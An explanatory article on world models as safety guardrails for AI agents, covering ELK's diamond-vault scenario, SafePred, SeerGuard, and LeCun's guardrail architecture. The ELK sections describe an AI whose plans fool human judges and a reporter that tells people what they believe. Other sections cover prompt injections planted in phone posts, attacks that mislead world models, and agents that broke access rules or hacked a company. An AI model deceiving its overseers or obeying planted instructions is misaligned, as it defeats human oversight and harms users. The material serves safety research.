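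$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The formula does not cover errors in the simulated steps.

The simulator's errors could still matter. Keeping the world model separate stops the assistant from distorting the forecast, but the assistant can still influence what the customer buys. If the simulator wrongly predicts that customers will love a certain brand, training will favour an assistant that recommends it. This is a form of model exploitation. Rewarding an AI for outcomes instead of approval also carries risks for oversight.

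### Rehearsing robots in generated video

By December 2025, video models were good enough for some of the rehearsals that Rahtz and colleagues had hoped for. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of policies for a two-armed robot using Google DeepMind's video generator, Veo 2. The researchers trained Veo further on robot recordings so that it could predict what the robot's four cameras would see after a given series of movements. Each policy chose movements based on the generated images, and Veo generated the next images. People then watched the resulting eight-second videos and marked each as a success or failure.

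The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. In the main comparison, eight versions of the policy attempted 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Veo ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. Developers could therefore use it to choose between two policies, but not to show that a policy fails less than once in a hundred attempts.

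They also tested unfamiliar scenes. An image editor changed the background, added a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or replaced the object the robot had to handle. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that a new object would reduce success the most and the toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but it covered only a few conditions. Policies were harder to compare on new objects because they all did badly. One reason was visible in the videos, where the robot reached for a familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

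The team looked for dangerous behaviour by generating scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. A language model discarded any scene in which the picture or the request alone settled what was safe. The remaining scenes exposed failures that depended on how the robot moved. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot touched a person's hand on the way. It also followed an instruction to close a laptop while scissors were lying on the keyboard, which could break the screen. Both failures occurred again when the team staged the scenes with real robots and props.

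This is useful because nobody had to put a hand in front of an untested robot to find the problem. But the team gave examples of confirmed failures and did not report how many dangers the video missed. Low predicted success rates also don't mean that the simulator overestimates danger, since a policy can fail harmlessly in the video and cause harm in reality. Veo also had trouble simulating contact between small objects, and sometimes made an object appear from nowhere during a grasp. The eight-second videos are too short to show many delayed harms.

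### When the picture looks fine but the diamond is gone

Judging predicted video also has a more basic problem, which better video would not solve. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show under each possible plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good to them.

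Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a perfect fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted video would seem to show the diamond on its pedestal, so people would approve the plan even though the diamond would be gone. The Doom controller succeeded in its imagined game because the world model was wrong. In the vault, the world model correctly predicts what the camera will show, but people misread the video.

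The disk agent could have the same problem without a thief, if people judged only a forecast of what the terminal will print.

To predict the fake diamond on screen, the model probably has to represent the theft in its internal calculations. Christiano and colleagues say the model in this sense "knows" about the theft. They call the task of getting a model to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The obvious approach is to add a second output, called the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

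Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. One, the direct translator, converts the model's internal information into an answer. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
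| The vault stops the thief | Diamond on pedestal | Safe | Safe |
| The thief openly takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone |
| The thief leaves an undetectable fake | Diamond on pedestal | Gone | Safe |

The direct translator uses the model's internal state $z$ to give the answer $T(z)$, while the human simulator uses the video $v$ and the plan $a$ to give $H(v,a)$. In every training example, $T(z) = H(v,a)$. The two differ only in the last kind of case, which people cannot label correctly. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* likewise explains that if the training answers contain no mistakes, training does not favour an AI that tells the truth over one that tells people what they believe.

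Labelling mistakes make matters worse. Suppose the video fools the trainers into mislabelling 5 of 1,000 cases. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 995, so training favours the human simulator.

Translation is also hard in itself. A person may think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", while the model may represent what is at every point in space. Christiano and colleagues show that this example is easily solved by finding the diamond's coordinates and checking which description fits. Nobody knows how to find such a translation for a large trained network whose internal state has no labels.

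### Proposed answers and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any plausible case in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. One such case is enough to reject the method. They accept, though, that a reporter trained on easy questions might turn out honest, since translating what the model has already worked out may be the most natural way to answer. Their argument shows that honesty is not guaranteed, but it does not show how often training would fail.

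*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* recommends having many independent sensors, since more cameras would make deception harder. It objects to relying on them, however, because a sufficiently capable planner might find a way around them all. The paper also considers it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

Developers could instead help people label harder cases, for example by giving them more time or AI assistants. But the reporter could then learn to simulate a person with this help, and it would still miss whatever that person could not discover. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that some things might remain undiscovered because training may build kinds of understanding that people could not reach through scientific inquiry with similar computing resources.

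Other proposals aim to make the human simulator harder to learn. One is to penalise complicated reporters, on the assumption that reading off a fact is simpler than simulating a person. But if the model represents the world very differently from people, translating its representation into human terms may be more complicated than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues considered several richer datasets and several training methods of this kind, and argued that none was sufficient.

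The Alignment Research Center then ran a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses pairs of situations with identical videos, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn this reward without becoming honest, by saying that the diamond is safe in both cases and phrasing the sentence differently when it is not safe.

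A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, looks for a way to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts tampering that only makes the diamond appear to stay. It proposes flagging predictions that the model produces through unusual internal processes. The monitor would not need to translate everything the model represents, but it would need a good account of what is normal, and it could raise an alarm about a new but harmless way of guarding the diamond.

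The two projects from 2025 address this problem only indirectly. The robot evaluation used four camera views, which makes an accident harder to miss, but the people scoring it still saw only images. They could not see that a pan was hot, for example, so a video of the robot resting a plastic bowl on it might look like a success.

Hindsight can expose a deception if the simulation runs long enough for someone to discover it. If the diamond's owner has it valued a year later, a simulation that covers that year could show the judges that it is a fake. But a planner that searches for futures the judges will approve would then favour a fake good enough to fool the valuer too.

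## Software agents that predict consequences before acting

An agent that operates a computer can take dozens of actions in one task, too many for a person to judge the predicted outcome of each. Newer predictive guardrails therefore use a language model to predict in words what a proposed action would do and then decide whether that outcome is acceptable. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail of this kind for agents that use the same screens, menus and files as a person.

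### Harm that a check on the current action misses

Many guardrails for such agents use the current screen and the proposed action to classify the action as safe or unsafe. These guardrails, which Chen and colleagues call reactive, can stop a danger that is already visible, such as a click on a phishing link.

They do less well when an agent changes the operating system's own version of the programming language Python to set up a project that needs a different one. The usual precaution is a virtual environment, which keeps the project's software separate from the rest of the computer, but the agent doesn't use one because the project's instructions don't mention it.

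The upgrade looks harmless at first, and it gets the project's code running. The damage appears later, when the program that installs software, or another important service, fails because it depended on the old version. Repairing this may require reinstalling the operating system. A reactive check is likely to approve the upgrade because nothing on the screen suggests danger. Similarly, clearing old logs frees space now but leaves nothing for a later audit to examine.

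A reactive check could stop the upgrade if someone had already written a rule against it. If the agent predicts consequences, its safety rules can describe bad outcomes, such as irreversible damage, without listing every action that might cause them.

### How SafePred checks an action

SafePred goes through these steps:

1. Before the task, a language model extracts safety rules from written documents and merges any that overlap. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.
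2. The agent writes a plan and proposes an action.
3. Another language model, acting as the world model, receives the proposed action, a text description of the screen, the task, the safety rules, the plan and up to seven recent steps.
4. It predicts the immediate change, such as a dialog box opening, and the long-term effect, such as an obstacle that nobody can remove.
5. It lists the safety rules that these outcomes would break and explains why. The violations determine a risk score.
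6. If the score is no higher than a threshold, 0.7 in the published examples, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and proposes something else, up to a maximum number of attempts.

For the long-term prediction, the world model writes a single judgement about where the action leads, without simulating the screens in between. Chen and colleagues chose this because errors build up over a series of predicted screens and an attacker could change the environment at any point along the way. The drawback is that a person checking the prediction has no intermediate states to inspect.

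In one example, an agent had to write and test a script that needed administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the password prompt. This would probably fail and could leave a guessed credential in a log. The action scored 0.8, so SafePred blocked it and told the agent to let the user handle the password. The agent then stopped at the prompt and waited.

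In another example, the agent kept opening the same bookmark dialog without making progress. This also scored 0.8, because it broke the rule about serving the task. SafePred's "risk" therefore includes ordinary incompetence as well as harm. In all four of the detailed examples, the blocked action scored 0.8 and its replacement scored 0.0, so they don't show that the score can separate a moderate risk from a severe one.

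### What the SafePred tests found

Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max, a larger model from Alibaba, as the world model. They ran 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark. In some, the agent might misbehave on its own, and in others it encountered a prompt injection, text planted in a document or web page to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. A second benchmark, WASP, tests prompt injections on websites.

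| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed safety rules | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed safety rules | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety instructions in the prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard (reactive) | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure, but most of the safety improvement on WASP did not require prediction. HarmonyGuard, which checks the agent's current output against safety rules and gives feedback, raised compliance from 54.8% to 92.9%.

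The rise in completed tasks is more surprising, since guardrails often make agents less useful. SafePred's feedback also gets the agent out of loops and corrects faulty code, which probably explains much of the rise. SafePred was only slightly better than the other guardrails at detecting unsafe steps. When each guardrail labeled single steps in recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%.

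There is little evidence on delayed harm, the problem that motivated SafePred. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The agent followed the safety rules in 41 of these tasks (93.2%) without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred, a difference of only three tasks.

The completion rate for these tasks also appears to be wrong. The paper gives SafePred 35.0% for completing long-term tasks and 34.0% for completing them within the safety rules. These are exactly its figures for all 100 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives 35.0%. The other figures make it possible to work out the right one. SafePred completed 35 tasks overall and 42.9% of the 56 short-term tasks, which is 24. That leaves

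$$\frac{35 - 24}{44} = \frac{11}{44} = 25.0\%$$

The same calculation gives 25.0% for completing long-term tasks within the rules. With SafePred, the agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

The same mistake affects the test of what long-term prediction contributes. When the team removed it from SafePred, the system completed 22.7% of the long-term tasks. That is one task fewer than at 25.0%, though the drop looks large when measured from 35.0%. Compliance fell back to about 93%, the level with no guardrail. Long-term prediction may well have prevented those few violations, but three tasks are too few to show how much it would help in general.

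The test conditions also favoured SafePred, because its safety rules came from the papers that introduced the benchmarks and so described what the tests would penalise. A language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules and, on OS-Harm, whether it had completed the task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and more capable agents may make fewer of the mistakes that SafePred corrected, or different ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks concentrate on immediate violations and rarely represent harm that is delayed or builds up gradually.

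SafePred roughly tripled the average time per task and nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed, although HarmonyGuard was just as slow. SafePred-8B, a much smaller world model trained on about 1,500 predictions from larger ones, reached 94% compliance on OS-Harm, but its training examples came from the same benchmark.

### Advisory and enforced predictions

A good result for a whole guardrail does not show that its predictions were right or that the agent used them. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the accuracy of predictions and the agent's use of them separately, using predictions modelled on SafePred's.

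The researchers compared three arrangements. With no prediction, the agent relied on its own reasoning. With advisory prediction, it could query a world model about a proposed action and then act regardless of the prediction. With enforced prediction, a guardrail checked the agent's proposed actions and blocked any it rated too risky. The agent had to submit each revision for a new check.

Each of four recent models served as both the agent and the agent's world model in two simulated environments. HarnessAudit contains digital workflows, such as filing a report, with limits on which tools and information each agent may use. IS-Bench contains household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. The HarnessAudit figures below are safety scores out of 100, and the IS-Bench figures are the percentage of tasks the agent completed with its safety confirmed.

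| Agent | HarnessAudit: none | Advisory | Enforced | IS-Bench: none | Advisory | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

In the digital workflows, enforced prediction raised the safety scores of all four agents by between 2.7 and 10.1 points, a better result for predictive guardrails than the paper's title suggests. Task-completion scores fell from 85.7 to 77.3 for GLM and from 89.8 to 85.2 for GPT-5.6-Terra, but barely changed for the other two agents. Advisory prediction had no consistent effect on safety. When a different model made the predictions for Qwen, advisory prediction again lowered Qwen's safety score and enforced prediction again raised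 it.

The household results are much less encouraging. Only Gemini clearly improved under enforcement, while GLM got worse. Without any prediction, the agents completed between 78% and 99% of these tasks, but they completed fewer than a third with confirmed safety. Part of that gap exists because the benchmark could not always establish whether a run was safe.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra's score fell by 5.5 points in the advisory column even though it never consulted the world model, so the drop must be due to chance or to being offered the tool. Without prediction, Qwen's HarnessAudit score varied between 76.8 and 78.8 across three sets of runs, so Gemini's 2.7-point gain there is weak evidence. The gains for Qwen and GLM are harder to attribute to noise.

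Enforcement also made the models process more text. The average per task rose from about 135,000 to 850,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in the digital workflows, or 6.31 times as much, and to 3.15 times as much in the household tasks. Each check sends the history and safety rules to the world model again, and each refusal leads to another proposal and another check.

An operator could save money by checking only actions that look hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending a message, but would then miss actions that prediction was supposed to catch, such as the Python upgrade, which did not look hard to undo.

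### How high accuracy can hide missed risks

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, using recordings of past runs. Accuracy, the share of all actions that the world model labels correctly, can be a very misleading measure when most actions are safe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are risky. The world model catches 20 of the risky ones and raises 10 false alarms:

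| | World model warns | World model does not warn |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action | 20 | 30 |
| Safe action | 10 | 940 |

Its accuracy is

$$\frac{20 + 940}{1{,}000} = 96\%$$

For safety, the more important measure is recall, the share of risky actions that it catches:

$$\frac{20}{50} = 40\%$$

Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 proposed actions are risky, and a guardrail issues 30 warnings, 20 of them correct. The guardrail is 96% accurate, but it lets 30 of the 50 risky actions through. A world model that never issued a warning would still be 95% accurate. Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, is 67% for this guardrail. Operators can use it to judge how often the guardrail interrupts unnecessarily.

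In the recordings, fairly high accuracy often went with weak recall across the seven prediction models. The team asked about the proposed action and later ones, up to five actions ahead in the digital workflows and two in the household tasks. Several models' recall dropped sharply after the first action, even where their accuracy stayed fairly stable. For Qwen, simulating each step in turn predicted the sixth action more accurately than predicting it directly but caught fewer risks, so choosing by accuracy would have favoured the worse safety check.

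This test is harder than a guardrail's task. The models had to predict whether one particular later action would be risky, which depends partly on what the agent does in between. A guardrail for the Python upgrade only needs to predict that something will break, not at which step.

Missing information also seems to cause some of the weakness. Recall was especially low in household tasks when the world model had only general guidance, and giving it the full safety rules for the task could improve this. For Qwen-AgentWorld, the language model trained to simulate computer environments, recall stayed comparatively steady in the digital workflows when the model predicted risks directly.

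Mei and colleagues found a similar contrast between short and long forecasts. Their language models picked the correct next screen from two options 77–86% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When the models had to write out a whole procedure, only 50–65% of their plans matched the correct one. With relevant tutorials, this rose to 85–95%. The correct procedures also came from tutorials, so part of the gain came from showing the models something close to the answer. Even so, the gain suggests that a world model can fail on long tasks because it lacks facts about the software, which developers can supply.

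### Scrambled and inverted predictions

To find out whether the agents used what the predictions said, Zhao and colleagues tampered with them. They kept the enforced arrangement and changed the feedback in several ways. They deleted the explanation, replaced it with irrelevant text or filler, or garbled its key words. In a more drastic version, they inverted the whole prediction, so that the guardrail treated actions it had predicted to be safe as risky and the reverse. The results for Qwen in the digital workflows included:

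| Feedback | Safety score | Task-completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction, enforced | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a trial run in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text did not remove the safety gain, and the score rose slightly. Zhao and colleagues correctly conclude that a guardrail can make an agent safer even if the agent does not use the prediction properly. The prediction could still have been useful, because the world model's verdict, risky or not, stayed the same in this condition and only the explanation changed. A veto can work even if the agent does not understand it, as when the e-pucks' consequence engine ruled out actions. The explanation seems to have mattered more for completing tasks, since an agent that knows why it was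 refused can fix the problem.

When the explanation was missing, irrelevant or garbled, GLM, like Qwen, scored higher on safety and lower on completion. Gemini did worse on both safety and completion, which suggests that it had been using the explanations.

With inverted predictions, Gemini got a safety score of 100, the highest in the table, and a completion score of 4.7. Most actions in these tasks are harmless, so a guardrail that blocks whatever it predicts to be safe will probably block nearly everything, and an agent that does very little breaks few rules. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score.

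The sandbox comparison tested whether better information would help. The system carried out each action in a separate copy of the environment and observed the result instead of predicting it. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and slightly improved its completion, but it was no safer than prediction for Qwen and GLM. Inaccurate predictions may therefore have limited Gemini's performance, while something else may have limited the other two.

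The sandbox checked one action at a time, so it could show that a step was harmless but not where later steps would lead. Like a reactive check, it would have missed the problem with the Python upgrade unless the trial continued until another program tried to use the old version. It also requires a copy of the environment, which is practical for a folder of files but not for another company's website.

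### Why agents waste good forecasts

When the agents could choose whether to consult the world model, they did so in 25% to 47% of the digital tasks and at most 16% of the household tasks. In the digital tasks, they changed their next action after 88% to 95% of consultations. However, the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one was only 0% to 20%.

The recorded reasoning suggests why. In one case, an agent had already drafted a compliance report and was about to file it when it consulted the world model, using the forecast as reassurance. The world model predicted no violation, so the agent filed the report unchanged, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

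Qian and colleagues saw similar behavior in models that could use a video generator to help answer questions about images. The models tended to use it to confirm a single guess, which can reinforce a mistaken belief. The researchers suggest that an agent should simulate several possibilities and compare them. For the disk agent, that would mean predicting the results of all three ways to free space instead of checking whether deleting the archives is acceptable.

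Simulating more often did not improve results. GPT-5 ran simulations in about a fifth of the tasks that required action and never for questions about images. Llama-4-Maverick ran them in more than 99% of the action tasks, but its success rate was 27%, compared with 35% without a simulator. Requiring agents to simulate before acting reduced average success further. Success was also lower in runs with more simulations, though agents may simulate more when tasks are difficult. Agents often repeated actions or revised their plans without making progress.

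Enforcement prevents an agent from ignoring a refusal, but the guardrail can still approve an action it previously blocked. In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the pour and returned advice to switch off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation did not allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model gave the action a risk score of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and the guardrail let it through. The run then failed its safety check.

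The world model's output included the fact that the power strip was still on, but it gave a low harm score partly because pouring was the core of the task. The action's value therefore reduced the harm estimate, a mistake that a separate harm threshold should prevent. A guardrail could avoid this by scoring harm without information about the action's importance to the task, and by requiring evidence that a hazard is gone before reversing a refusal.

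### Guardrails trained to recognise risk

Zhao and colleagues mostly tested general-purpose language models instructed to predict risks. Several projects from 2026 instead train a world model for this job. Their designs address some of the faults that Zhao's team found, but the team did not run the same tests on these guardrails.

*DreamGuard* (2026) replaces written forecasts with a compact numerical state, similar to the latent states in SafeDreamer. The model first learns from recorded runs how that state changes, then learns to estimate risk from it. It gives separate estimates for the immediate hazard of an action and for the risk accumulated over the run so far. The second estimate could help with harm that comes from a series of individually harmless steps. But as with other numerical states, people cannot easily check the forecast.

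*JANUS* (2026) addresses the shortage of examples of delayed harm by generating them. Language models invent tasks, tools and sometimes hostile content, then simulate how an agent would proceed, and a reviewer removes unsuitable runs. The examples cover risks from the user, the environment and the agent itself. The guardrail then trains jointly on recognising present risks and predicting unsafe outcomes from an unfinished run. According to Zhao and colleagues, this training rewards predictions that improve the final safety judgement, which targets the gap they found between making a forecast and using it. How well the guardrail works on real tasks depends on whether the simulated agents get into the same kinds of trouble as real ones.

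The most detailed results come from *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a guardrail for agents that operate mobile phones. It uses a fairly small model trained on 148,000 examples that combine predictions about phone screens with judgements about safety. SeerGuard first rejects openly malicious requests. It then describes the screen each proposed action would lead to, labels the action safe or unsafe, and ends the task if the action is unsafe.

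The test used 150 high-risk tasks and 100 low-risk ones. In 136 of the high-risk tasks, the user's instruction looked harmless and the danger appeared only on the phone. For example, a user asks the agent to read the latest post in a notes app, and the post contains an instruction to buy shares.

Yu and colleagues summarise SeerGuard's errors in a weighted score, where lower is better:

$$\text{risk cost} = \alpha H + (1-\alpha) R$$

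$H$ is the share of high-risk tasks that the agent completed, $R$ is the share of low-risk tasks that it refused, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse the first error is. With $\alpha = 0.8$, SeerGuard cut the score from 0.301 to 0.145 for an agent based on GPT-5.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, which treats the two errors as equally bad, it fell only from 0.192 to 0.173. Two scores with different weights are enough to work out $H$ and $R$. A matching pair of scores for correct behaviour gives the share of low-risk tasks completed. The approximate rates are:

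| Agent | High-risk tasks completed, alone | With SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks completed, alone | With SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 13% | 92% | 65% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 46% | 16% | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% | 13% | 42% | 34% |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the harmful completions for each agent. It also stopped the two stronger agents from finishing about a quarter of the harmless tasks. That may be acceptable when an agent is making a bank transfer, but it would be a nuisance when it is setting an alarm. One reason harmless tasks go unfinished is that SeerGuard ends the task, whereas SafePred lets the agent try again. Ending the task does have an advantage, because repeated attempts make it more likely that a harmful proposal will get through.

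Checking each action accounted for most of the reduction in risk. For the Qwen agent, this check alone reduced the risk cost to 0.141, close to the full system's 0.135, while screening the instructions alone left it at 0.310. This supports checking actions in context, but it doesn't show how much predicting the next screen contributes, because no version left out that prediction while keeping the safety training. Prediction without enough safety training was not sufficient. In a separate test, a model trained only to predict phone screens recognised 51% of harmful runs, compared with 79% for SeerGuard's model.

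SeerGuard also has much lower overhead than guardrails that call a large model for every check. It added about 1.7 seconds per action, but the Qwen agent's average task time fell from 3.49 to 3.35 minutes because SeerGuard ended some tasks early.

The planted instruction to buy shares targeted the agent, but an attacker can also target the guardrail's forecasts. *False Prophets* (2026) reports that inputs designed to mislead world models made them mispredict in up to 95% of cases.

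False alarms may be a bigger obstacle in everyday use. The separate test used complete recordings of 102 harmful runs and 102 harmless ones. SeerGuard's model caught 79% of the harmful runs, and 66% of its warnings were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 41 of the harmless runs, or 40%. The warnings look fairly reliable only because half of the recordings were harmful. If 50 runs in 1,000 were harmful, then at the same rates the model would catch about 40 and raise about 380 false alarms, so roughly nine warnings in ten would be wrong. Ordinary tasks are probably easier to recognise as harmless than the ones in the benchmark, but a user who sees many mistaken warnings may well switch the guardrail off.

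## LeCun's proposal to build safety constraints into planning

SafePred and SeerGuard check actions that an agent has already proposed. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun instead suggested an architecture that judges predicted outcomes while searching for an action. In later lectures he added explicit safety terms, which he calls guardrails. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was at Meta when he wrote the paper and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up developing the idea.

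LeCun called it a position paper and acknowledged that other researchers had already formulated almost all of its ideas. His aim was to combine them into one system.

### The parts of the architecture

Suppose a robot has to carry a pot of hot soup to a table. Its perception module estimates the current state of the room from sensor data. Its world model predicts how a given series of actions would change that state.

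LeCun wants the world model to predict an abstract representation of the future instead of a picture of it. He calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The representation can leave out details that are irrelevant or impossible to predict, such as individual ripples in a bowl of soup.

The cost module is the outcome evaluator. It gives each state a single number, and lower is better. The number has two components:

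- The intrinsic cost is fixed and judges the state itself. LeCun's examples for a robot include dangerous heat, excessive force and a low battery. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds the violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints.
- The critic is a trained network that estimates the intrinsic costs still to come.

The actor is the planner. It proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor repeatedly adjusts the sequence until the total is low. The robot then carries out the first action or first few, observes the result and plans again. Engineers call this model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the system learns its world model and part of its cost function from data.

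The system also has a short-term memory module, which stores states and their costs, and a configurator module, which adjusts the other modules for the current task.

### Penalty or constraint

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) separated the task cost from the guardrail costs, which he described as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The task cost measures how far the robot ends up from its goal. The guardrail costs apply to every predicted state along the way. If the system simply adds them up, it looks for the actions $a$ that minimise

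$$F(a) = C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i w_i\,G_i(\hat{s}_t)$$

Here $\hat{s}_t$ is the predicted state after $t$ steps, $T$ is the horizon, $G_i$ is the cost from guardrail $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight.

Suppose the soup robot has one guardrail, which costs nothing as long as the robot stays at least a metre from people and rises as it gets closer. It compares two plans, with invented numbers:

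| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost in each predicted state | Total if $w = 1$ | Total if $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk close past a child | 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Take a detour | 8 | 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 8 |

The robot walks close past the child with a weight of 1 and takes the detour with a weight of 3. But if someone moves a sofa and the task cost of the detour rises to 20, the robot walks close past the child again, because the total cost of doing so is only 11. The designers would now need a weight above 6, and they can't know in advance how inconvenient the safe plan might become.

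A hard constraint, like the disk agent's harm threshold, removes the trade-off:

$$\min_a \; C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_i(\hat{s}_t) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } i \text{ and } t$$

The robot then takes the detour, no matter how long it is. If no plan satisfies the constraint, the robot needs a fallback, such as putting the pot down.

LeCun has described his guardrails sometimes as constraints and sometimes as costs. The slides for his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, *World Models: Enabling the next AI revolution*, refer to accomplishing a task "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests a constraint. The diagrams in the same slides label the guardrails as costs, and in the 2024 lecture, the system minimises all its objectives together.

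In LeCun's 2022 paper, the configurator sets a weight for the current task that multiplies each intrinsic cost. A cost that nobody can alter still gives little protection if the configurator can reduce its weight to almost nothing. A guardrail that is meant to be immutable therefore also needs a fixed weight, or must be a hard constraint.

### The argument for "safe by design"

LeCun wants systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that large language models depend on fine-tuning.

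Fine-tuning is further training that makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. Developers can cover only some of the situations a model will encounter, so an unfamiliar request may still get a dangerous response. Fine-tuning doesn't require the model to check the consequences of its answer.

A system that acts only through constrained search has to check every plan against its guardrails. An unusual request can change its task but can't remove the guardrails. If no plan passes, the system has nothing to carry out. The guardrails also apply to tasks nobody thought of during training, and engineers can inspect them separately from the rest of the system. On this basis, LeCun claims in his 2024 slides that guardrail objectives can make AI systems "safe by construction".

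LeCun told an audience at Brown that choosing an action without being able to predict its consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026). This agrees with the general case for machine imagination. The stronger claim, that the system must respect its constraints, is true only for the constraints as written and the states the system predicts.

The guarantee also covers only actions found by the planning search. The 2022 paper describes a second way to act, called Mode 1, in which a policy chooses actions without using the world model or the costs. Planning is slow and occupies the system's only world model, so LeCun suggests training the policy to imitate finished plans. The robot can then repeat familiar tasks quickly. But a policy trained on safe plans can still do something unsafe in a new situation, which is the weakness LeCun sees in fine-tuning. To keep the guarantee, the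 system would have to check the policy's actions against the guardrails as well.

LeCun's 2024 slides also argue that language models become unreliable over long answers. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$, an answer of 300 tokens would be correct only about 5% of the time. This calculation ignores the possibility that a model notices and corrects a mistake. By the same arithmetic, long rollouts in a world model, including LeCun's, would also become unreliable.

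His contrast between the two kinds of system is too sharp in another way. The 2026 slides describe agents based on language models as unable to imagine the effects of their actions. But SafePred gives such an agent a forecast of those effects, and an enforced guardrail can block the actions the agent proposes.

LeCun sounded less pessimistic about fine-tuning in 2026 than in 2024, when he claimed in his slides that language models of the current type cannot be made non-toxic and are not controllable. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that developers can fine-tune them to avoid dangerous answers, according to Park Ji-eun's report for iNews24 (2026). He was arguing against calls to slow AI development.

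### Rogue agents and the aims of AMI Labs

LeCun blames recent AI incidents on poor human oversight and system design, not on a lack of world models. They include an attack in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an interview with Fortune on 1 October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), he called the incidents "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, adding that their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed.

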